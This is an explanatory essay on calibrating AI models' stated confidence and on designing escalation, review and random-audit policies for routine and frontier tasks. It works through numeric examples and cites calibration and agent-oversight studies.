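The LifeEval averages from Michael and colleagues can illustrate this kind of harmless error. Between the hardest and easiest questions, confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true chance of success rose from 9.6% to 92.0%. The straight line through these two points is:

stated confidence = .288 + .562 × true chance

Suppose a model follows this line exactly. Its confidence covers a narrower range than the true chance of success, but a task with a better chance always gets a higher number. Confidence equals the true chance at 66%, and the model is overconfident below that point and underconfident above it.

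| Minimum chance of success the company wants | What it gets by using the same number as its threshold | Threshold it should use instead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Accepts tasks with a chance as low as 38% | 57% |
| 66% | Accepts tasks with a chance of 66% or more | 66% |
| 80% | Accepts only tasks with a chance of 91% or more | 74% |
| 90% | Accepts nothing | 79% |

A threshold of 50% is too lenient, and one of 80% is too strict. At 90% the company would escalate everything, because this model reports only 85% confidence even on tasks it always gets right. The hard-easy effect can therefore cause too little review or too much, depending on whether the threshold is below or above the point where confidence equals accuracy.

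Resetting the threshold fixes the problem. To do this, the company needs to know what success rate corresponds to each level of reported confidence, but not why the model's confidence is compressed. If it has a fixed number of reviews and starts with the tasks where the model is least confident, it doesn't need to change anything, because the compression doesn't change the ranking of the tasks.

The line comes from averages over eleven models, and individual models may not follow it. Confidence followed the true chance closely in the reasoning models but, on average, much more loosely in the others. Stretching compressed confidence back out also magnifies any random variation in it. With a slope of .562, a 5-point error in the reported confidence becomes a 9-point error in the estimated chance of success. With a slope of .1, it becomes a 50-point error. Stretching can't help with a model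 like Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence hardly changed with difficulty and so contains no information about difficulty to recover.

The correction also has to be based on the kind of work the company will use it on. If the same reported number means different things for routine and frontier tasks, a single line can't describe both.

### Second case: good calibration overall, bad calibration on frontier tasks

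Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 tasks, 900 routine and 100 frontier. The model reports either 90% or 60% confidence.

| Tasks | Stated confidence | Number of tasks | Number right | Proportion right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 800 | 744 | 93% |
| Routine | 60% | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| Frontier | 90% | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Frontier | 60% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| All | 90% | 860 | 774 | 90% |
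| All | 60% | 140 | 84 | 60% |

Across all tasks, the model is perfectly calibrated at both levels of confidence. But its overconfidence score is −4 points on routine tasks and +36 on frontier tasks, which is a strong hard-easy effect.

With a threshold of 80%, the company accepts the 860 tasks rated at 90%. Only 7% of these are frontier tasks, but they account for 30 of the 86 accepted errors, or 35%. An accepted frontier task is about seven times as likely to be wrong as an accepted routine one.

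Moving the threshold doesn't help. Since the model reports only two numbers, the company can accept everything, escalate everything, or accept only the tasks rated at 90%. Here is what each policy costs if an error costs $100, a review costs $16 and reviewers correct 80% of errors:

| Policy | Reviews | Errors remaining | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 142 | $14,200 |
| Escalate tasks rated below 80% | 140 | 97 | $11,960 |
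| Escalate everything | 1,000 | 28 | $18,840 |
| Escalate routine tasks rated below 80%, and all frontier tasks | 200 | 73 | $10,520 |

The last policy is the cheapest, and it requires knowing which tasks are frontier tasks. The company pays for 60 more reviews than with a single threshold of 80%, but saves $1,440 overall.

In this case the ranking is wrong too. Frontier tasks rated at 90% succeed half the time, while routine tasks rated at 60% succeed 72% of the time, so the company is reviewing the safer group first. If it could review only 140 tasks, reviewers would see about 69 errors instead of 56 if they took all 100 frontier tasks and 40 of the routine tasks rated at 60%.

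Several of the mechanisms psychologists have proposed lead to this second problem. A judge who uses fixed cut-offs, or ignores the alternative answer or the base rate, will give the same confidence rating to tasks with very different chances of success.

### Separate thresholds and group-wise calibration

Fumera and colleagues proposed setting a separate threshold for each answer a classifier could give, higher where the estimated probabilities are too high and lower where they are too low. They proved that for any rejection rate, some set of these thresholds gives accuracy at least as high as Chow's single threshold. They tested the method on 10,944 pixels from aerial and radar images of English farmland, which two classifiers sorted into five types of ground cover, such as carrots and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at the rejection rates tested, up to 20%. However,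 they chose the thresholds using the same test data on which they measured accuracy, which favors the method with more thresholds to adjust.

The alternative is to correct the confidence figures and keep one threshold. Overall calibration isn't enough for this, because errors on different kinds of task can offset each other. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, give the example of a model that is underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis, a branch of mathematics. *Multicalibration* is a stricter standard that requires confidence to match accuracy within every group *g* on a chosen list:

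P(right | confidence = p, and the task is in group g) = p

The groups can overlap, so a task might be both a frontier task and a security task. A standard algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, weighted by how common the combination is, and replaces the confidence there with the observed success rate. It repeats this until the remaining errors are small. In the example with 1,000 tasks, it would change 90% confidence to 50% for frontier tasks and to 93% for routine ones. A single threshold of 80% would then work because it would apply to the corrected confidence levels.

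A simpler correction adjusts each group's average. Subtracting 36 points from every frontier report turns 90% into 54% and 60% into 24%. These figures are a few points off the true success rates of 50% and 30%, but they lead to the same decisions.

The decisions can also be more certain than the estimated success rates. With 30 successes out of 60, the true success rate for frontier tasks rated at 90% could plausibly be from about 37% to 63%, which is entirely below the 80% threshold. If the success rate were close to the threshold, many more tasks would be needed to tell which side it was on. Detommaso and colleagues also warn that their method can overfit when there are few examples for a combination of group and confidence level.

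Another weakness of their definition of approximate multicalibration is that it allows larger errors in rare groups, because the permitted error is a fixed tolerance divided by the group's share of all tasks. In the example, frontier tasks are a tenth of the work and have an average squared error of .132. With a tolerance of .02, their limit would be .02/.1 = .2, so the uncorrected model would already count as approximately multicalibrated. A company that cares most about a rare class of task should check that class directly.

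Group-wise calibration predates language models. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) traces it to two 2017 papers, one by Kleinberg and colleagues on fairness in risk scores and another by Pleiss and colleagues.

### Do real models have offsetting errors?

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) found a close parallel to the second case. They studied a system that estimates the probability that an answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, is correct. They had already calibrated the system separately for each topic. For computer-security answers that it rated between 70% and 80%, its average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct.

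They then split these answers by whether the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning. Accuracy was 50.0% when it had and 90.6% when it hadn't, but average confidence was about 76% in both groups. Calibrating by topic had hidden the difference in accuracy because both groups were in the same topic.

Adding groups based on the written reasoning reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions, compared with using topics alone. This suggests that the type of task isn't always enough to identify the risky outputs. The signs Fedorova and colleagues used appear only after the model has worked on the question, but are available before anyone checks the answer.

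Researchers call the remaining differences between tasks with the same confidence *grouping loss*. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) separates the harm from bad decisions into a part that ordinary recalibration can remove and a part due to grouping loss. Recalibration can remove all of the avoidable harm in the LifeEval illustration but none of it in the example with 1,000 tasks, where it is all due to grouping loss.

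*Beyond calibration* (2022) reports that grouping loss was the larger problem for ConvNeXt, an image-recognition network, and that other vision and language models still differed substantially between groups after recalibration. In one comparison in *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), standard calibration improved the overall match between confidence and accuracy but raised grouping loss from 0.95 to 1.14. Good overall calibration is therefore weak evidence that a threshold will work on a particular class of tasks.

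### When a stricter threshold makes accepted tasks less accurate

In the example with 1,000 tasks, the 80% threshold does at least improve accuracy on accepted frontier tasks, from 42% to 50%, but this isn't guaranteed. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested image and text classifiers on five datasets, accepting only predictions above a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five, but on a set of celebrity photos it reduced accuracy in the group where the classifier was already worst.

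On another dataset, the classifier judged how two sentences were logically related. Accepting only the more confident half of its predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. Accuracy rose in every group, but the gap between these two widened from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues explain how a stricter confidence threshold can lower accuracy on the predictions that remain. They score each prediction by its confidence, positive if it is right and negative if it is wrong. Suppose the scores in a group follow a bell curve. If the classifier is right more than half the time, the curve's center is above zero, and a stricter threshold removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. If it is right less than half the time, the center is below zero, and a stricter threshold removes a larger share of the right answers,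 because the most confident predictions are the most likely to be wrong.

This is a real danger for frontier tasks, which often have success rates below 50%. But the result also depends on the shape of the distribution, so a low success rate alone doesn't prove that confidence is misleading. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved only 10% of the open geometry conjectures it tried, yet its confidence still ranked them fairly well.

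The classifiers in these experiments had learned cues that usually worked but failed in some groups, like the soccer cue for German cities. For example, chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lungs often show a chest tube, so a classifier may rely on the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Jones and colleagues found that thresholds worked much better on models trained to be about equally accurate in every group. A company can't use that solution if its model can't yet do frontier tasks as well as routine ones.

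### Why random error matters to a threshold

A company that uses a confidence threshold to decide what to escalate selects tasks by the AI's stated confidence, so it is exposed to the overconfidence that Erev and colleagues traced to random error.

Suppose three models each answer 100 hard questions, with a 60% chance of being right on each, and 100 easy questions, with a 90% chance on each. All three average 66% confidence on the hard questions and 84% on the easy ones, so they have the same hard-easy effect.

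- The **compressed** model reports 66% on every hard question and 84% on every easy one.
- The **noisy** model behaves like the earlier judge with 200 answers, reporting 60% or 90% but giving the wrong one of the two a fifth of the time.
- The **uninformed** model can tell hard questions from easy ones only about 89% of the time. It reports 63% when a question seems hard and 87% when it seems easy, which are the correct probabilities given what it knows.

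The company accepts the answers to which each model gives the higher of its two numbers:

| Model | Stated confidence in accepted answers | Proportion right | Errors per 100 accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 84% | 90% | 10 |
| Noisy | 90% | 84% | 16 |
| Uninformed | 87% | 87% | 13 |

On the answers the company accepts, the first model is underconfident, the second is overconfident and the third is calibrated. The company can't tell from the hard-easy effect alone which correction to make. Stretching confidence away from the middle is the right correction for the compressed model, but it would make the noisy model's overconfidence worse.

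Averaging many independent reports on each question would bring the noisy model's confidence close to 66% on hard questions and 84% on easy ones. The noisy model would then behave like the compressed model, and a threshold between those numbers would accept only the easy questions. Averaging wouldn't help the uninformed model, which needs better information about difficulty.

Random error can also cause the problem in the second case, even if it is equally common on routine and frontier tasks. Suppose a model has either a 90% or a 30% chance of succeeding at each task, and it reports the wrong one of these numbers a tenth of the time. Of 100 routine tasks, 90 have the higher chance. The model rates 82 tasks at 90%, and 89% of those succeed. Of 100 frontier tasks, only 10 have the higher chance. The model rates 18 at 90%, but half of those ratings are errors, and only 60% of the 18 tasks succeed.

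The model has no special bias about frontier tasks. High confidence is less reliable on them because fewer of them deserve it, so the same error rate in the confidence ratings means that a larger share of the tasks that look safe aren't. A company that dismissed the overconfidence as noise would accept 40 errors per hundred frontier tasks rated at 90% confidence.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

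Luck on a short test is different because it doesn't carry over to new tasks. It affects even Merkle's perfectly calibrated judge. Suppose a company checks 20 tasks in each of 20 classes, and the model's true success rate is 90% in all of them. Each class has about a 4% chance of 15 or fewer successes, so the company should expect roughly one class to look this bad by luck. A stricter threshold for that class would waste reviews.

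The table covers the main causes. More than one can affect the same model, so a company may need to combine remedies.

| Cause of the apparent effect | Does it persist in use? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Luck on a short test | No | Check new tasks before changing the threshold |
| Test questions chosen because they are misleading or because models fail them | Only if the company's tasks go through a similar filter | Measure calibration on a random sample of the company's own tasks |
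| Random error in reported confidence, including at the ends of the scale | Yes | Average repeated reports, then reset the threshold |
| Compressed confidence that keeps tasks in the right order | Yes | Reset the threshold |
| Sound reasoning without enough information about difficulty | Yes, when tasks are grouped by difficulty | Give the model its success rate for the task class, or calibrate each class separately |
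| Fixed cut-offs, neglect of the alternative or of base rates, or cues that fail on frontier tasks | Yes | Calibrate each class separately, or give each its own threshold |
| Confidence unrelated to correctness within a task class | Yes | Use the success rate for the class to decide whether to accept or escalate all of it |

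## How to escalate unusually hard tasks

A company that gives frontier tasks to a model has four main ways to decide what people review. It can use one recalibrated threshold, set a threshold for each task class, review everything in certain classes whatever the model's confidence, or choose a threshold with a statistical method that limits the error rate. This comparison assumes that the model reports honestly and isn't trying to get bad work past a reviewer.

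| Design | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One recalibrated threshold | A random sample of checked tasks from the company's usual work | Frontier tasks with the same confidence as much safer routine ones |
| A threshold per task class | Class labels assigned before the work starts, and enough checked tasks in each class | Rare or new classes |
| Mandatory review of named classes | A list of classes and enough capable reviewers | Hard tasks that nobody listed, and errors that reviewers can't find |
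| A threshold with a statistical guarantee | A random sample of checked tasks that resembles future work | Any change in the tasks or the model |

A company could combine these designs by reviewing all tasks in its worst classes, using thresholds for the rest, and auditing some of the tasks it accepts.

### One threshold or several

Setting a single threshold requires checking the fewest tasks, because every checked task helps to estimate how often the model is right at each level of confidence. But if a tenth of the company's work is frontier work, a random sample of 300 tasks contains only about 30 frontier ones, so the routine tasks largely determine the threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the model was perfectly calibrated overall even though half of its accepted answers on frontier tasks were wrong.

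Separate thresholds avoid this, but they need more data. Checking 100 tasks in each of 20 classes takes 2,000 reviews, and some frontier classes may not contain 100 tasks. If a company checks ten tasks in a class and finds five errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

Statisticians often deal with small samples by borrowing information from other classes:

estimated error rate = (errors found + k × usual error rate) / (tasks checked + k)

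Here *k* is the number of checked tasks that the usual error rate counts for. If the usual rate is 10% and *k* is 20, five errors in ten tasks give an estimate of (5 + 2)/30, or 23%. This is the same kind of weighted average that Moore and Healy's rational judge uses, and it also makes unusually hard classes look easier than they are. If the company calculates the usual rate only from other frontier classes and gets 40%, the estimate is 43%.

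A new class of tasks has no track record, so the cautious default is to review every task in it until the results show that accepting some without review is worthwhile.

### Mandatory review of named classes

If even the model's most confident answers in a class of tasks are wrong too often, the company can review every answer in that class and doesn't need a confidence threshold. This approach requires a success rate for the class but no confidence figures, so it suits models like the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested, whose confidence hardly separated successes from failures.

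Success rates can differ widely between classes of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs trained models for users, both for August 1 to October 18.

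The length of a task made less difference. In October the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The two types of work may be extreme cases, but they suggest a company that escalated only long tasks would miss many of the risky ones.

These rates also go out of date quickly. For the four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate was 13% in March. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the rise may not be due only to better agents. Either way, a list of risky classes drawn up in March would need revising by October. The rates could also fall, for instance if people start to trust a model and give it harder work under the same label.

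An agent that stops and asks for help hasn't completed the task alone, but it hasn't given a wrong answer either. OpenAI's figures therefore don't show that 21% of the finished monitoring tasks were wrong. A company needs to measure the error rate for finished work separately.

Mandatory review also depends on recognizing which tasks belong to the risky classes. A bug fix may look routine until the agent discovers that it involves an undocumented system, so the company needs a way to relabel a task partway through. People may also label hard tasks as routine to avoid waiting for a reviewer. Imperfect labels can still help a lot. In the example with 1,000 tasks, 30 wrong frontier outputs got through at 90% confidence. If people mislabeled a random fifth of the frontier tasks as routine, mandatory review of the rest would reduce that number to about 6.

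### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A company that tries several thresholds on a sample and keeps the one with the best results may have picked one that did well by chance. Risk-controlling methods account for this. The company first chooses a maximum error rate for accepted tasks, such as 10%, and how sure it wants to be of staying below it, such as 95%. It then checks a random sample of tasks and tests thresholds in order, starting with the strictest. For each threshold, it calculates an upper bound on the error rate, the highest rate still plausible given the results.

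Here is a made-up example:

| Threshold | Sample tasks accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 2 | 2% | 6% |
| 90% | 200 | 10 | 5% | 8% |
| 85% | 300 | 24 | 8% | 11% |

The company stops at 85% because the upper bound there is above 10%, and it uses the 90% threshold. The guarantee is valid because the company tests the thresholds in a fixed order. It can choose a threshold whose true error rate is above 10% only if the first such threshold it tests passes, and the chance of this is at most 5%. If it tested the thresholds in any order and kept the most lenient one that passed, it would have several chances to pass such a threshold by luck.

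Jung, Brahman and Choi applied this approach to language models that judge other models' answers in *Trust or Escalate* (2025). A cheap model judges first, and if its confidence is too low, the case goes to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. They tested it on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. On a subset where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, their method guaranteed that level while giving a verdict in almost 80% of cases, so a guarantee needn't mean escalating nearly everything. But the guarantee was only for agreement with people's preferences, and on frontier tasks people may prefer a wrong answer.

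Conformal prediction, a related method, gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The company uses checked examples to decide how unlikely an answer must be before the system leaves it out, so that the set contains the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. The system can then accept the answer if only one remains and escalate the task otherwise.

However, the 90% applies to all tasks together, not just the accepted ones. If 500 of 1,000 tasks have one remaining answer, and all 100 permitted misses are among those 500, 20% of the accepted answers are wrong. The method is also hard to apply to work such as writing software, where nobody can list all the possible answers. Directly controlling the error rate among accepted tasks avoids both problems.

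Both methods assume that future tasks resemble the sample. In the example with 1,000 tasks, a tenth were frontier tasks, and 10% of the tasks accepted at 90% confidence were wrong. If frontier tasks grow to 40% of the total and the model behaves as before in each class, 20% of the accepted tasks will be wrong. A guarantee that the error rate is at most 12%, correctly calculated from the original mix, would no longer hold.

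If only the mix of tasks has changed, the company can give frontier tasks more weight in the sample and recalculate. It can't do this for a kind of task that the sample doesn't contain. This is a serious limitation for frontier work, where people often use a model for something it hasn't done before.

Separate guarantees for each class still hold when the mix of tasks changes, but every class then needs its own sample. Even if the model makes no errors, the company has to check 29 accepted tasks in a class before it can be 95% sure that the error rate is below 10%. For the frontier tasks in the example, where half of the most confident answers are wrong, a large enough sample would rule out every threshold. The company would then escalate the whole class, as it would under mandatory review.

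### Can models recognize the tasks they will fail?

If models knew which tasks were too hard for them, they could assign the class labels themselves. *Wrong and More Confident* tested whether models know this, using 60 unpublished graduate microeconomics problems. Thirty-eight models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it, and separately answered it several times. Some versions included a red herring, an irrelevant passage that did not change the right answer.

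| Model's difficulty rating | Number of model–problem pairs | Accuracy without the red herring | Accuracy with the red herring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 565 | 67% | 49% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 617 | 68% | 53% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 604 | 59% | 49% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 371 | 38% | 32% |

The models did much worse on the problems they rated hardest, but they were no more accurate on problems they rated 1 to 4 than on those rated 4.2 to 6.5. The overall correlation between rated difficulty and accuracy was only −.19.

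By a rough estimate from the table, sending the hardest-rated group to reviewers would escalate 17% of the problems and only about 27% of the errors. Accuracy on the accepted problems would be about 65%, compared with 60% if the company accepted everything.

A company might do better with a single model. The table combines 38 models that may use the scale differently, so a rating of 5 from one could mean the same as a 7 from another. The models also rated the problems before attempting them, and they may judge difficulty better afterward. Newer models did when Kale compared their confidence before and after an attempt.

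The red herrings reduced accuracy by 18 points in the group of problems the models rated easiest and by 6 points in the group they rated hardest, so a low difficulty rating didn't protect against being misled. The drop was smaller in the hardest-rated group partly because models had never solved 42% of those problems even without the red herring, so their accuracy on them couldn't fall. In the easiest-rated group, the figure was 14%. The models also rated problems 0.18 points easier on the ten-point scale when the problems included a red herring, but this difference could be due to chance.

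Inconsistent reasoning and disagreement among repeated answers may also fail as warning signs. When the researcher asked for explanations, the final answer followed from the written reasoning in about 86% of responses without a red herring and 85% with one, while accuracy fell from 62% to 49%. A reviewer who checks only whether the answer follows from the reasoning would miss many of the new errors. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as the others. Models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so agreement among their answers could lead reviewers to trust errors.

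### Do deployed agents ask for help on harder work?

While working on a task, a model can ask questions instead of rating the task's difficulty. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. As tasks became more complex, Claude asked for clarification more often and people interrupted it more often, but Claude's questions increased faster. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest ones. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and people interrupted in 7.1%.

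So agents ask for more help on complex work, but often for reasons other than doubt about their own ability. In The Decoder's breakdown, 35% of stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to get credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. A complex task involves more of these decisions, so even an agent with no idea of its own limits would probably ask more questions.

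The usage data also don't show whether Claude asked questions more often on the tasks it would otherwise have failed. To find out, a company could compare error rates on similar tasks where the agent did and didn't ask questions. If finished tasks are wrong just as often whether or not the agent asked questions, the fact that it asked none isn't a reason to accept its work.

Human oversight can become less frequent as tasks get harder. On Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies build its models into their own software, people had some form of oversight over 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code. On complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, they had oversight over 67%. One likely reason is that complex tasks involve too many steps for a person to approve each one.

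Experienced users of Claude Code also approve fewer steps in advance. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving each step to intervening when they notice a problem, which doesn't help with problems they can't notice.

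Help during a task can still be valuable, because answering an agent's question early may take a person much less time than finding the resulting mistake in the finished work. Companies should therefore encourage agents to ask, but shouldn't rely on their questions to catch the tasks that need review.

### Random audits of accepted tasks

Reviewers see only the tasks that a company escalates, so the company also needs to check some accepted tasks to learn how many errors it is letting through. It should choose those tasks at random, because checking only the outputs that look suspicious won't show the error rate for the rest.

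If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random audits is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after *n* audits without an error:

95% upper bound ≈ 3/n

Showing that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 audits without an error. If the auditors find any errors, it takes more:

| Errors found | Audits needed to show an error rate below 1% |
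|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The company should set the number of audits in advance. If it keeps adding audits until the result looks good, the 95% figure no longer applies. It should also expect some good classes to fail. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 audits without an error.

These numbers apply to each class separately. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the company accepted 60 frontier tasks at 90% confidence. At that rate, it would need 5,000 tasks to get 300 accepted frontier tasks, and it would have to audit all 300. Auditing a random 2% of all accepted tasks would be far less useful, since it would cover only about one frontier task per 1,000 tasks overall.

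Finding a very bad class takes far fewer audits than proving that a class is safe. If half of the accepted frontier tasks are wrong, ten audits have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one error and will find five on average. A company can start with a few audits in every class, then audit more where it finds errors or where a mistake would be especially harmful.

The company also only needs to know whether the error rate is low enough that reviewing every task would cost more than it saves, which doesn't always require showing a rate below 1%. If the break-even rate is 6.25%, 47 audits without an error are enough, and if it is 20%, 14 are enough.

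These calculations assume that auditors recognize every error, but an auditor who can't judge the work may miss some. If auditors recognize only a share *v* of errors, the upper bound rises to about 3/(*v* × *n*). Showing an error rate below 1% then takes about 375 audits without a detected error if auditors catch 80% of errors, and about 1,200 if they catch 25%.

### How good are reviewers on hard work?

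The same problem affects ordinary review. If an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $50, the cost rule from the previous section gives these break-even points:

| Share of errors that reviewers correct | Review pays if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6.25% |
| 25% | 20% |

Hard tasks may also take longer to review. If an error costs $1,000, and a review costs $200 and corrects only 25% of errors, the review pays only when the chance of an error is above 80%.

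Reviewers can also make things worse by changing outputs that were right. If this happens to a share *h* of the right outputs they see, and spoiling one costs as much as missing an error, review pays when:

P(model is wrong) > (c/L + h) / (v + h)

Here *c* is the cost of a review and *L* the cost of an error, as before, and *v* is the share of errors that reviewers correct. If reviewers introduce errors into 5% of correct outputs, the thresholds in the table rise from 6.25% to about 12% and from 20% to about 33%.

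Research on hard questions suggests that a reviewer's expertise matters a great deal. *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) reports that experts answered 65% of its graduate-level science questions correctly in their own field. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they had web access and spent an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing would give 25%.

Reviewing an answer can be easier than producing one, for instance when the reviewer can run a program and see whether it works. But spotting a mistake in a persuasive answer can be harder than avoiding that mistake oneself. So these results don't give a correction rate for reviewers, but they make it unlikely that reviewers will correct 80% of the errors if a company assigns frontier tasks to whoever is free.

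Reviewers may also defer to the model. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which of two options the agent favored, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If the agent had favored each option equally often and had no influence, they would have chosen it about 50% of the time. Both options were defensible, so the analysts weren't missing errors, but a reviewer who defers this much when the model is wrong will correct few errors.

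As a safeguard, reviewers could write down their own view of the main decisions before they see the model's recommendations. The trial didn't test this. The extra step also makes a review take longer, so it makes most sense for tasks where an error would be serious.

Paying more for an expert can be worthwhile. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people who knew the subject of the work succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. Subject knowledge mattered more than coding skill. These people were directing the agent, not reviewing its finished work, but the same knowledge should also help reviewers.

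For example, an expert might charge $150 per review and correct 80% of errors, while a generalist charges $50 and corrects 25%. If the output has a 50% chance of being wrong and an error costs $1,000, the expert's review saves an average of $250 after the fee, and the generalist's saves $75. At these prices and correction rates, the expert is the better choice whenever any review is worth paying for.

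Companies can estimate their own correction rates by planting errors in some outputs and counting how many the reviewers fix. They should do this separately for frontier tasks, since a reviewer who finds nearly every error in routine code may find few in a new research method. The planted errors also need to resemble the model's real ones, because typos or obviously wrong figures would inflate the estimate.

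### When there are too few reviewers

Even capable reviewers may not have time to review every task a threshold selects. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. It identifies human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half the work week to read everything their agents produced. In response, employees built tools to monitor the agents' work.

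Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the agents spend more time waiting for human input than working, and that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, letting an agent wait for a good review may do little harm. But a company that measures its success by how busy its agents are will be tempted to hurry the reviewers.

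When reviewers are short of time, a review costs more than the reviewer's pay, because it takes the place of another review. The company can allow for this by raising the review cost in the rule until the number of escalated tasks fits the time available. If reviewers correct 80% of errors and an error costs $1,000, increasing the review cost from $50 to $150 raises the break-even chance of an error from 6.25% to 18.75%.

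This doesn't always put the hardest tasks first. Suppose reviewing a frontier task saves $400 on average and takes four hours, while reviewing a routine one saves $150 and takes one hour. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer can save $800 on two frontier tasks or $1,200 on eight routine ones. The frontier tasks would come first only if their errors cost more or the reviewer could check them faster.

Mandatory review is especially vulnerable to a shortage of reviewers, because the rule still requires a review when nobody has time to do one properly. Suppose 100 tasks need review, 30 of them are wrong, and the reviewers have time to check only 50 carefully. If they choose 50 at random and correct 80% of the errors in them, they correct about 12. If they skim all 100 instead, they must catch and correct more than 40% of the errors to do better.

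A company with more mandatory reviews than its reviewers can handle should give the model fewer tasks that require review, instead of asking for quicker reviews. For some frontier work, checking the output may take an expert as long as doing the task. If the model also gets most of those tasks wrong, the company will usually do better to give them to the expert from the start.
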